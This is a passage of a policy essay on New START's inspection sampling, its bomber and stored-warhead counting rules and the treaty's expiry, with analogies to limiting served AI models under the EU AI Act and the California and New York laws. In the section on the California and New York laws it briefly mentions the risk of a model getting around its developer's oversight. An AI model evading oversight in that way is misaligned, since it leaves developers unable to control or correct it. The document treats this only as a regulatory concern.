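|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula treats each choice as independent, as if inspectors could pick the same missile twice. This makes little difference for a large force. If a country has 400 missiles and inspectors choose ten different ones, the 65.1 percent chance rises to 65.6 percent.

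If 40 of those 400 missiles each carry three undeclared warheads, the country has 120 more than it admits, so a declared total of 1,550 would really be 1,670. Inspectors would have about a two in three chance of finding a false declaration within a year and would almost certainly find one within five. The country could lower the chance of discovery by putting the extra warheads on fewer missiles. Five extra on each of 24 missiles also makes 120, but only 6 percent of the missiles would then be falsely declared, and the chance of discovery within a year would fall to 46 percent. The number of warheads a missile can hold limits how few missiles the country could use.

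Small violations would be much harder to find. Four missiles with three extra warheads each would probably go undetected for five years, but they would add only 12 warheads to a force of 1,550.

The inspectors' choices would not really be random, which could help either a cheating country or the inspectors. A country could put its overloaded missiles on submarines at sea or on mobile launchers away from their bases, where inspectors could not reach them. A submarine base met the treaty's threshold with only 30 percent of its missiles present, so up to 70 percent could be out of reach on the day of a visit. But submarines eventually return to port, and inspectors could use intelligence to choose a base or missile that looked suspicious. They could also compare the base's total with the figure in the latest six-monthly update, although an honest owner might have changed some loads since then.

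A single discovery would also be hard to explain away, because the host would have put a false number in writing on the same visit, with the base frozen. A country considering cheating would have to weigh the value of a few extra warheads against the chance of being caught in a provable lie.

### Were the checks weaker than START's?

Some American critics argued in 2010 that New START's verification was weaker than START's. Their most obvious evidence was that New START allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, while START had allowed 28. The Union of Concerned Scientists replied that each Type One inspection combined two of START's, one to check the data on a base and one to count reentry vehicles. Counting each of the ten Type One inspections as two and adding the eight Type Two inspections gives 28. The number of Russian sites had also fallen, from about 70 under START, including some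 in other former Soviet republics, to 35. If American inspectors visited no site twice, they could see about half the sites in a year, compared with 40 percent under START.

This reply is persuasive about bases and depots but less so about warheads. Merging two inspections does not increase the number of missiles that inspectors open, and New START relied more on opening missiles than START did. Under START, an owner had little to gain by exceeding the number listed for a missile type, which was usually the most warheads tested on that type, whereas under New START any missile carrying fewer warheads than it could hold had room for undeclared ones. The Union of Concerned Scientists is right that New START was the first treaty to verify actual warhead numbers, but ten missiles a year was a small sample for doing so.

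Critics had a stronger case over Votkinsk, the plant where Russia built its mobile missiles. Under START, American monitors had watched the plant continuously. The Bush administration agreed to end this, and Russia rebuffed later American attempts to restore it. New START relied instead on 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, together with identifiers and inspections at bases. But notice covered only the missiles that Russia chose to announce, and production plants were not on the list of Type Two sites. The treaty did not cap spare missiles, so an undeclared missile from Votkinsk would have breached the notification rules but affected the totals under the three central limits only once it was in a launcher.

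The two sides also exchanged less telemetry, the technical data that a missile transmits during a test flight, than under START. They had needed this data under START because the treaty based each missile type's warhead number partly on tests. New START counted actual loads and did not ban new types of missile, so they no longer had a comparable need. They still exchanged data on up to five launches a year to build confidence. Having less telemetry did not make the warhead count harder to check, but it gave each side less information about the other's new missiles.

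Secretary of Defense Robert Gates told Congress that he expected the inspections to provide all the data needed to verify compliance. The Union of Concerned Scientists concluded that the United States would be able to detect "any militarily significant breach". American officials fell back on this standard, which is more modest than detecting every breach, once inspections stopped.

### The record

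Inspections could begin in April 2011, 60 days after the treaty entered into force. The quotas allowed the two countries a combined 36 inspections a year, or a little over 300 by March 2020, when both sides paused them because of the coronavirus. Inspections never resumed. According to The Independent, the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission last met in October 2021, and in August 2022 Russia suspended its cooperation with the inspection rules in protest at American support for Ukraine. The Arms Control Association reports that Russia had also complained of unequal access to American sites. Russia then called off a commission meeting planned for November 2022 in Egypt.

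On 31 January 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections, and that the United States could not certify Russian compliance. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the department judged that Russia was probably under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of 2022, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant.

Three weeks later, on 21 February, Russia announced that it was suspending its implementation of the treaty. By the next month it had stopped sending the required notifications, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*. It also stopped the six-monthly data updates. Russia nonetheless said repeatedly, in public and in private, that it would stay within the central limits.

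American assessments then became less certain each year. The next annual report found no significant Russian activity above the limits as of 1 July 2023, but warned that American confidence would fall if Russia continued to withhold verification, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. In January 2025, the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) stated that the United States could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2024. The United States had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but judged that Russia had probably been near the 1,550 ceiling for long periods and might at times have gone slightly over it.

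That finding stops short of an accusation. A country near the limit can cross it unintentionally. For example, a country with 1,500 deployed warheads would exceed the limit if it returned the previous section's hypothetical 80-warhead submarine to service before unloading other missiles. While the treaty was working, an inspection or a data update might have settled the question, but by January 2025 American inspectors had not inspected a Russian missile for almost five years.

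The uncertainty was greatest where the treaty had relied most on inspections. The United States could still rule out a large expansion, but not a few dozen extra warheads on missiles already in their launchers. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative notes in *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* that these annual reports ended when the treaty expired.

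## Counting a bomber as one warhead

For missiles, New START counted the reentry vehicles on board, and inspectors could check the number. For bombers, the negotiators returned to START's method of assigning a fixed number. Each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead toward the 1,550 limit, whether it carried bombs, cruise missiles or nothing, and however many weapons it could hold.

### Why the missile rule would not work

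According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. If the treaty had counted only the weapons on board, every bomber would have counted as zero warheads, although crews could have loaded it with weapons stored at or near its base.

The negotiators could have counted the stored weapons instead, as the United States had done for its own bombers under the Moscow Treaty. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists reported in March 2010 that American negotiators had wanted to count actual weapons again. American officials told him that Russia refused because it did not want inspectors in the weapons bunkers at its bomber bases. Without access to the bunkers, neither side could have checked the other's count.

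Aircraft are much easier to count than weapons in a bunker, so the treaty counted aircraft, and the negotiators had to decide how many warheads each one would represent. They chose one, a number that both the Congressional Research Service and the Arms Control Association describe as arbitrary.

The official analysis defends the one-warhead rule as a deliberate discount. A ballistic missile can reach the other country in about half an hour, while a bomber takes many hours and its government can call it back on the way. This makes bombers poorly suited to a surprise attack on the other side's missiles, and a country facing them has less reason to fire early in a crisis. Both governments therefore regarded bombers as stabilising.

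This is a good argument for a low number, but not for choosing one over three or five. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as START had for some bombers, or 12, roughly the middle of the range that American and Russian bombers could carry. When reporters asked Ellen Tauscher, the American under secretary for arms control, the same question, she replied that she would rather talk about why the treaty was important.

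### What START had done

START also discounted bombers, but by less. The number of warheads it counted for each bomber depended on whether the bomber could carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles, which a bomber can fire from far outside the other side's air defences.

| Bomber | Most weapons it could carry | Counted under START | Counted under New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 20 | 10 | 1 |
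| Soviet or Russian, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles | 16 | 8 | 1 |
| Other nuclear bombers | 16 or more | 1 | 1 |

The START I text published by the US State Department limited the discount to the first 150 American cruise-missile bombers and the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the largest number of cruise missiles its type and variant was equipped to carry. The first 150 American bombers counted as 1,500 warheads but could carry up to 3,000, while the 151st could count as 20. New START had no such threshold. It restrained the number of discounted bombers only by counting each one toward its limits of 700 and 800.

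START was harder to verify because it counted some bombers as more warheads than others. A country could lower its count by nine by passing off a cruise-missile bomber as an ordinary one. START therefore presumed that if one bomber of a type carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, they all did, unless inspectors or satellites could see a difference. New START counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, so this distinction no longer affected the count.

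### The American bomber force in 2020

The United States had two types of nuclear bomber under New START. Ford (2010) writes in *The “New START” Agreement* that the B-52 could carry up to 20 nuclear weapons and the B-2 up to 16. Kristensen gives a single maximum of 16 for Russian bombers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) uses State Department data to list the American forces that counted under the treaty on 1 September 2020.

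| Bomber | Deployed | Maximum load | Treaty count | Count at full load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-52 | 36 | 20 | 36 | 720 |
| B-2 | 12 | 16 | 12 | 192 |
| Total | 48 | | 48 | 912 |

The treaty counted 864 fewer weapons than the bombers could carry. American missiles carried another 1,409 warheads, which brought the official total to 1,457. (The primer prints 1,467, but its rows add up to 1,457.) With every bomber fully loaded, the total would have been 2,321, about 50% above the limit.

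The figure of 912 is the most weapons these aircraft could have carried, not the number the United States had assigned to them. Kristensen's estimates for 2010 put the number of American weapons the rule left out at about 450, whereas Ford's figures imply a gap of 1,076 at full load.

The same force would have counted as 372 warheads under START's rule, since the 36 B-52s carried cruise missiles and the 12 B-2s did not. That would have brought the American total to 1,781. Even counting three warheads per bomber would have brought it to 1,553, just over the limit. The negotiators would probably have set a different limit if they had chosen a different number per bomber, but the choice still mattered because it determined how much a bomber counted relative to a missile. A deployed Minuteman III, an American ICBM with one warhead, counted once toward each of the three limits, and so did a deployed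 B-52. Replacing a Minuteman III with a B-52 would therefore have made room for up to 19 more weapons without changing any of the totals.

### Did the limit reduce anything?

The White House presented the limit of 1,550 as 30 percent below the Moscow Treaty's ceiling of 2,200. Kristensen, who wanted both countries to ratify New START quickly, objected that most of this reduction came from what he called a "fake" counting rule. He estimated that the United States then had 2,100 deployed strategic warheads, including weapons at bomber bases, and that Russia had 2,600. Under the new rule, the same forces would count as about 1,650 and 1,740 warheads.

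On these estimates, the United States needed to cut its count by 550 warheads to reach 1,550, and the new rule cut it by 450. Russia needed to cut its count by 1,050, and the rule cut it by 860. The rule therefore produced about four-fifths of each side's required reduction before either had retired a weapon.

Ford made a similar point with the American force of 2010. Its 44 B-52s and 16 B-2s counted as 60 warheads but could carry 1,136. If the United States had also put a single warhead on each of its 786 ballistic missiles, it could have had 1,922 warheads ready for use, more than the 1,700 at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range. The new treaty might therefore not have required any reduction.

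Kristensen also objected that the new rule removed an incentive to keep bomber weapons off bases. Over the previous five years, the United States had moved many of these weapons from its bomber bases to central storage sites, where they did not count under the Moscow Treaty. Under New START, a base with 22 nuclear B-52s would count as 22 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds of weapons. He further objected that the low bomber count left more of the 1,550-warhead limit for missiles, the fast weapons that the discount was supposed to discourage.

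In the rule's defence, the comparison with the Moscow Treaty fits the United States better than Russia. Russia had never included bomber weapons in its total under that treaty, so counting each bomber as one warhead was slightly stricter than its earlier method.

The warhead total also understated the reductions that the other two limits encouraged. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Snapshot of the Strategic Missile and Bomber Force*, the United States had 77 B-52Hs and ten B-2s deployed in September 2014. Together they could have carried 1,700 weapons. By September 2020, after the United States converted 41 B-52Hs to conventional use, the deployed force could carry 912. The maximum load fell by 788 weapons, but the treaty's warhead count for bombers fell by only 39.

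Ford complained that the White House had oversold the cuts. He did not think the rule was dangerous. He agreed with the Obama administration that bomber weapons were not a great worry in themselves, and he cared more about transparency between the two countries than about numerical limits.

Bombers are slow, which is a reasonable answer to the worry about bomber weapons but not to Kristensen's point about missiles. START dealt with that problem through a separate sublimit. Of the 6,000 warheads it allowed, no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, so a country could not use all the room left by discounted bombers for missile warheads. New START dropped this sublimit along with the others. The United States did not use all the room it gained, since its 2020 total was 93 below the limit, but the treaty would have allowed it to.

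### What inspectors could check at an air base

Type One inspections covered air bases as well as missile bases. At an air base, the host listed in writing the number of deployed bombers of each type based there, the location of the absent ones, and the number of nuclear weapons on each bomber present. The host also listed the number of warheads the treaty counted for the base, but did not have to state how many weapons were in storage.

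According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis*, the team could choose up to three bombers to examine. Inspectors confirmed each bomber's type, read its identifier, and had up to 15 minutes each to look at it. They could see into the weapons bay and under the wings, where some bombers carry weapons on pylons. The rules on covers and on objects declared non-nuclear were much the same as for missiles. The visit could last no more than 30 hours.

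Inspectors could also look inside buildings to check the host's declaration that they held no bombers. The treaty based access on size, so at an air base a bunker too small to hold a heavy bomber stayed closed.

If the owner was honest and had kept to its usual practice, the inspectors would find three empty aircraft. The inspection tested whether each side kept its bombers unloaded, as the rule assumed, and whether the number of bombers was right. Finding the aircraft empty did not show how many weapons the base held, and it did not affect the warhead count. If the host had declared six weapons on a bomber and inspectors had found six, the bomber would still have counted as one warhead.

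The fixed number could also be too high. Retired bombers in storage still counted as deployed, because a storage site was not a repair or production facility. The Federation of American Scientists found 30 retired B-52Gs listed as deployed at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, though they were at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona. The Air Force explained that the accounting requirements had led it to list them as based at Minot and visiting Davis-Monthan.

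The 30 bombers at Davis-Monthan each counted as one warhead under the limit until the United States eliminated or converted them, although it had no plans to store nuclear weapons there. Inspectors could place tamper-proof seals on the weapons bays of bombers that the Air Force had sealed for long-term storage, then return to check that the seals were intact, but those bombers still counted.

### Accuracy and agreement

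Counting each bomber as one warhead gave the wrong number for almost every bomber, but both sides could calculate the same total from a list of aircraft. Each side could check much of that list by satellite, and inspectors could check the rest without entering a weapons bunker. An accurate count would have required each side either to open its bunkers or to trust the other's figure. The rule also made the bomber count less vulnerable when inspections stopped, because the United States had never needed to know how many weapons a Russian bomber carried.

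An attribution rule works best when its error is about the same for everyone and too small to be worth exploiting. New START's rule met the first condition reasonably well, since both countries had bombers able to carry many weapons. It met the second less well, because a bomber counted as one warhead could carry up to 20. The cost of new bombers and the limits of 700 and 800 did more than the rule to keep either side from exploiting this.

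A limit on served AI models that presumed every accelerator was in use could also assign each type of chip a fixed amount of inference. But developers would buy more of any type whose figure was set too low. The figures would also need regular revision, because better software can make the same chip serve many more requests within a year or two, whereas a B-52 could carry no more in 2020 than in 2010.

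## Stored warheads and how they could return to missiles

New START set no limit on stored warheads of any kind, including those in bunkers at bomber bases. It also set no limit on spare missiles or on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for regional wars. If a crew removed four of a missile's eight warheads, the country's official total fell by four. The country could keep those four warheads and put them back later, a step arms controllers call uploading.

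### Why the treaty left the reserve alone

A silo is a large concrete shaft that cannot move, so once satellites have found it, they can watch it for decades. A warhead in its reentry vehicle is roughly as tall as a person, and a truck can carry several into any guarded building. Inspectors could count every warhead in a country's declared bunkers and still not know whether the country had others elsewhere.

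Secrecy made a cap on stored warheads harder to verify. New START's neutron test could show that an object on a missile was not nuclear, but a cap on stored warheads would sometimes require proof that an object was a real warhead. If a country claimed to have destroyed 500 warheads, for example, inspectors would want to confirm that the objects it took apart were not fakes. Radiation measurements detailed enough to confirm this can also reveal how much plutonium a weapon contains and how it is arranged. Russia had already refused to let inspectors into its bunkers at bomber bases, even though they would only have been counting.

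The United States also wanted a reserve. The Pentagon's 2010 *Nuclear Posture Review*, published two days before the treaty was signed, planned to keep the ability to return stored warheads to missiles in case a type of warhead or missile developed a fault or relations with Russia collapsed. The United States had stopped producing new warheads around 1990, so it could replace a faulty type only with weapons it already had.

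American officials hoped a later treaty would cover stored warheads. When President Obama signed New START in Prague, he said he wanted further talks with Russia on reducing tactical and non-deployed weapons. When the Senate approved the treaty that December, it told him to seek talks on tactical weapons within a year of the treaty taking effect. No such treaty followed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), the first Trump administration offered in late 2020 to extend New START briefly if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, but Russia refused.

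### How many warheads each side has

The Federation's researchers estimate both arsenals every year. Their 2025 *Nuclear Notebooks* split them as follows.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| On missiles or at air bases | 1,770 | 1,718 |
| In storage | 1,930 | 2,591 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,309 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,477 | 1,150 |
| Total | 5,177 | 5,459 |

The first row exceeds 1,550 for both countries because the Federation counts the weapons stored at bomber bases, while New START counted each bomber as one warhead. The American figure also includes about 100 tactical bombs in Europe. Of Russia's 2,591 stored warheads, 1,477 are tactical, which leaves 1,114 for long-range missiles and bombers.

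The stockpile totals had barely changed a year later. *NBC News* (2026), a summary of an American report by the Romanian agency Mediafax, gave about 3,700 American warheads and more than 4,300 Russian ones in August 2026. The Associated Press put each side above 5,000 in November, which matches the totals that include retired warheads. Retired warheads can remain intact for years. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* reports that the United States took about 15 years to dismantle its 400 W84 warheads.

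The American estimate is more reliable because the US government published its stockpile total, 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. Russia publishes no such figure, and outside estimates differ. Gebara (2026), a US Air Force general, told a House panel in April that Russia had about 2,000 tactical warheads, over 500 more than the Federation of American Scientists estimates. That difference, in one category of stored weapon, is about a third of New START's warhead limit. A treaty that capped stored warheads would have needed a far better way of counting them than intelligence estimates.

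### How crews would load them

To upload a missile, crews bring warheads out of storage, open or remove the missile's front section, and fit more reentry vehicles to the "bus", the platform that releases them one after another in flight. They then close the front section and return the missile to service. The work on one missile is routine and resembles a warhead inspection, but bringing hundreds of missiles and warheads together takes time because the number of trained crews is limited.

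The Federation's February 2026 estimates show how much the pace would vary.

| Force | Time needed | Warheads it could add |
|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Days or weeks for weapons already at their bases | Up to 800 available |
| American submarines | Many months | 400–500 realistically, 800–900 in theory |
| American silos | Considerable time, with no firm figure | Up to 400 |
| Russian bombers | Relatively quick | Hundreds |
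| Russian submarines | No estimate | 200–300 |
| Russian land-based missiles | No estimate | About 400 |

Bombers are the quickest to arm with stored weapons because crews only have to move bombs and cruise missiles from a bunker to an aircraft. Hundreds of American weapons are already at the bases, and others could come from central depots. New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it carried, so either side could legally enlarge its ready force this way throughout the treaty's life. The main deterrent was the risk of exposing nuclear weapons on loaded bombers to accidents and terrorist attack. The United States took its own bombers off alert more than 30 years ago.

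Submarines have to return to port to take on more warheads, and they return in rotation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 12 operational American submarines carry around 1,000 warheads. Each submarine has 20 missiles, which works out to just over four warheads per missile. Each missile can hold eight, so filling them all would add about 900. The Federation thinks adding about half that many is more realistic. If every missile were full, a president would have no missile with only a few warheads for a small strike.

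The US Navy could also reopen the 56 tubes at issue in the 2018 dispute, four on each submarine, which it closed to meet the treaty's limits. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reverse these conversions after 1 March 2026, a few weeks after the treaty's expiry. The work would take several months and perhaps years, and the Federation expects strong opposition to it inside the government. Congress has also authorised the Air Force to make its converted B-52s nuclear-capable again, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* (2026). None of this would have breached New START, which would already have ended, but Russia was right to suspect that the United States could undo the conversions.

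**Silos** would be slower still. All 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead. About half have a type of reentry vehicle that crews could fit three to a missile, which would bring the total to 800 warheads (200 missiles with three and 200 with one). TWZ reports that some missiles would first need a new bus, and that the cost, the time and the supply of suitable warheads are unclear. The Air Force also keeps 50 empty silos in working order, but the Federation estimates that loading them would probably take several years. The crews and money would have to come from a nuclear modernisation programme that is already late.

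The United States could deploy at most about 3,500 warheads, with 800 in silos, up to 1,900 on submarines and 800 on bombers. That is nearly double its present deployed force and almost its whole stockpile. The Federation says that Russia's deployed arsenal could nearly double too, but the increase would be smaller based on the Federation's own stockpile figures. Deploying all 1,114 of Russia's stored long-range warheads would raise its total from 1,718 to 2,832, an increase of 65 percent. To go further, Russia would have to build more warheads or adapt tactical ones. The Federation considers a maximum upload by either side highly unlikely.

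### Why the limits could work without capping the reserve

A country that secretly began loading stored warheads onto its missiles would have needed months to gain a large advantage, and its rival could have loaded warheads from its own reserve. If Russia had gone from 1,550 deployed warheads to 1,950, the United States would still have had most of its submarines at sea, carrying more warheads than Russia could hope to destroy. A lead of that size would have been politically alarming, but it would not have let Russia disarm the United States.

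Satellites can also photograph some of the activity, such as a submarine staying in port longer than usual or convoys visiting one silo after another. They cannot show how many reentry vehicles a crew has fitted, though the Federation notes that the United States suspected from its own intelligence, without inspections, that Russia had slightly exceeded the limit in 2024.

A country can deploy stored warheads only if it has room for them on missiles in launchers, and New START capped empty launchers as well as loaded ones. But American launchers could have held more than twice the 1,550 warheads the treaty allowed, so the limit depended more on the months of work needed to load more than on a shortage of space.

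A limit on served AI models could not benefit from a similar delay, because copying a file and loading it into memory does not require a port visit or a convoy.

### Since the treaty expired

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without inspections or data exchanges. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the United States had still sent no formal reply by 4 February 2026, the day before the treaty ended. Axios reported that negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed an informal six-month arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

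On the day the treaty expired, Trump called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The next day, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that any new agreement should cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including tactical ones, and address China's growing arsenal. He also said that the president could order the country's "non-deployed nuclear capacity" into use, so using the reserve that New START had not limited was now an openly stated option.

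Sergey Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. The result was close to the arrangement Putin had proposed, except that the United States had promised nothing and neither side could inspect the other. The year Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

American officials have described uploading as a choice they have yet to make. "Nothing's changed" since the expiry, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said in TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry* (2026), adding that senior policymakers would discuss the matter. The Air Force said it was ready to put several warheads on Minuteman missiles if the president ordered it. It has also tested an unarmed Minuteman III with two reentry vehicles since the treaty ended, but this is weak evidence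 of a change. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles* (2026), the Air Force ran similar tests with three reentry vehicles in 2023 and 2024, when New START was still in force. Russia's restraint is harder to judge because the main public assurance is Lavrov's statement, and crews could add warheads to missiles on submarines or in silos without outsiders seeing.

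Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate Armed Services Committee in February that if Washington ignored Putin's offer and began expanding its force, Russia might return stored warheads to missiles faster than the United States could. Her argument is a reason to keep the limits even without verification. Some Republicans in Congress disagree. Members of the House Armed Services Committee argued in 2023 that limits the United States could not enforce did nothing for its security.

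Talks have been slow to start because the three governments disagree about who should take part and what to discuss. Trump wants to include China, which has refused, pointing out that its arsenal is much smaller. AP's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda* (2026) estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads. Russia will not discuss nuclear weapons separately from its wider relations with the United States, including American support for Ukraine.

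Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that nobody could win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no negotiations on limits. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

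The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, called the summit a possible starting point but said there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, according to *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026), a report by the Spanish public broadcaster RTVE. He wanted any agreement to cover everything that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for artificial intelligence were a good thing.

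## The line between a stored model and a served one

New START could define a deployed missile by its physical presence in a launcher. A limit on served AI models would need an equally plain way to tell them from stored ones. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have already defined when a developer puts a model into use, though for other purposes. At least one company has taken a model out of use and put it back.

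### The states a model can be in

A trained model can be in any of six states.

| State | Is an instance running? | Who can send it requests |
|---|---|---|
| Archived | No | Nobody |
| Loaded but idle | Yes | Nobody yet, though it could start answering at once |
| Internal use | Yes | The developer's own staff and software agents |
| Selected customers | Yes | Outside organisations that the developer approves |
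| Public | Yes | Anyone who signs up |
| Published weights | On other people's hardware | Anyone with enough accelerators to run it |

Unlike a missile, which is either deployed or non-deployed, every served model is also stored, because loading it leaves the file on disk. The "stored" category therefore has to include only models that are not being served.

A loaded but idle model is neither merely stored nor being served, because it has an instance but answers no requests. An operator might keep idle instances to absorb a sudden rise in demand. New START counted bombers as deployed even when they carried no weapons, and a treaty on AI would do well to count idle instances as served. Otherwise a developer could keep thousands of them and put them all to work on the day it left the treaty. The rule would also be simpler to check, because an inspector would only have to establish that the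 weights were in an accelerator's memory, not whether anyone had sent a request.

Instances used for testing and training are harder to classify. Developers run many instances during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts its weights according to the results. They also run instances to test models for dangerous behaviour. These instances answer requests, but the requests come from the developer's test software. A strict limit that counted them would discourage safety testing, while exempting them entirely would let a developer relabel ordinary work as a test. A treaty could instead cap test instances, as New START capped test bombers at ten for each side.

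A developer can reverse most of these states by shutting instances down. It cannot reverse publication, because other people then hold copies.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act uses two terms for the moment when a product comes into use. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as first making an AI system or a general-purpose AI model available on the Union market in the course of commercial activity, whether for payment or free. It defines "putting into service" as supplying an AI system for first use, either to another organisation or for the supplier's "own use in the Union". A general-purpose model is one that can do a wide range of tasks. A system is the product built around a model, such as a chatbot.

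The first term clearly covers customers. The law firm Freshfields lists the Commission's examples, which include access through an API (an interface that lets other software send requests), a cloud service, a public repository, a chatbot, and a copy on a customer's own infrastructure. For this term, the Act does not distinguish between a few chosen customers and the general public, so a sale to a single European company could be enough.

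Lawyers disagree about internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use their own unreleased models, argues that a developer that supplies a model to its own staff has put it into service for its "own use". The definition of putting into service weakens this argument because it mentions systems but not models. That probably helps few developers, since staff almost always reach a model through a chat window or a coding tool, and a model with such software around it looks like a system. The words "in the Union" are a bigger problem for the argument, because a developer whose staff and data centres are all in the United States could reasonably say that it has supplied nothing for its own use in Europe.

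The Commission has a separate argument that avoids this gap. Its guidelines, summarised in its *General FAQ*, extend "placing on the market" to a model used for internal processes if those processes are essential to a product or service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the Union. On this view, a company that used an unreleased model to run part of a service it sold in Europe would be covered, but one that used the same model to plan its next training run might not be. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, which it has been able to do with fines since August 2026.

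Recital 97, one of the introductory passages that explain the Act's purpose, exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes, with the same two exceptions for essential processes and people's rights. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital adds that general-purpose models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", but it excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. Article 3 contains a similar exclusion.

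A developer's staff may use its most capable unreleased model to do AI research. The recital would always cover such a model because it poses systemic risk, but the exclusion might also apply because the model is being used for research before release. That depends on whether "research" means research on the model or research that the model carries out. The first, narrower meaning fits better with the word "prototyping" beside it, but a developer would have good reason to argue for the wider one, which would exempt the automated AI research that worries Barnett most.

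*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) concludes that whether the Act covers internal use is an open question. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds several ways the Act could cover it, though key boundaries are still untested. Ansari, citing Pistillo, is more confident that the Act applies to internal systems with only narrow exceptions, but he adds that nobody has worked out how the obligations would operate during inference. The more cautious reading seems right until a court rules on the research exclusion.

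### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines deployment more simply. According to the unofficial copy of the statute in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), to "deploy" a model is to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. Under this definition, a developer could run a million instances for its own purposes without deploying the model.

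The legislators saw this problem and dealt with internal use separately. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must explain how the developer manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, and how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of these internal risks.

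The law does not define "extensively". One company might take it to mean access for all its engineers, and another might take it to mean any use by autonomous agents. This vagueness is tolerable in a reporting law, because the developer has to describe its own practice anyway, but in a treaty with a numerical limit it would be the main point of dispute.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026. The definition of "deploy" in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* now matches California's, and most of the duties on internal use match too. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

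An earlier draft of the New York bill, published by the State Senate, defined "deploy" as using a model or making it available to others, except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it would have banned some internal use. The amended law requires developers to describe and report the risks of internal use, but contains no such ban.

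One provision in the amendment may still reach internal use. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The law does not define "operate", but the word would add little unless it covered models that the developer runs for itself. The statement must identify the company, its main owners and its contacts, and developers renew it every two years. It does not have to list the company's models or the number of copies running unless the state office asks.

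| State of the model | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Archived | Not on the market | Not deployed, but large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights |
| Loaded but idle | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Internal use | Disputed | Not deployed, but large developers must assess and report the risks |
| Selected customers | On the market, if the customers are in the EU | Deployed, unless access is mainly for development or evaluation |
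| Public | On the market | Deployed |
| Published weights | On the market | Deployed |

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* describes the two state laws as the most explicit attempts to address internal use among the frameworks it compares. They are still of limited help to a treaty, because all these laws apply to events, while New START's counting rules depended on a launcher's current condition. A silo's status changed every time a crew took its missile out or put it back. By contrast, a developer places a model on the European market once, when it first makes it available, and in California it publishes a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. After that, the model has the same legal status whether it has ten customers or ten million, and that status does not change if the developer stops serving it. The AI Act does define "withdrawal" and "recall",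 but these are measures for removing an unsafe product from the market.

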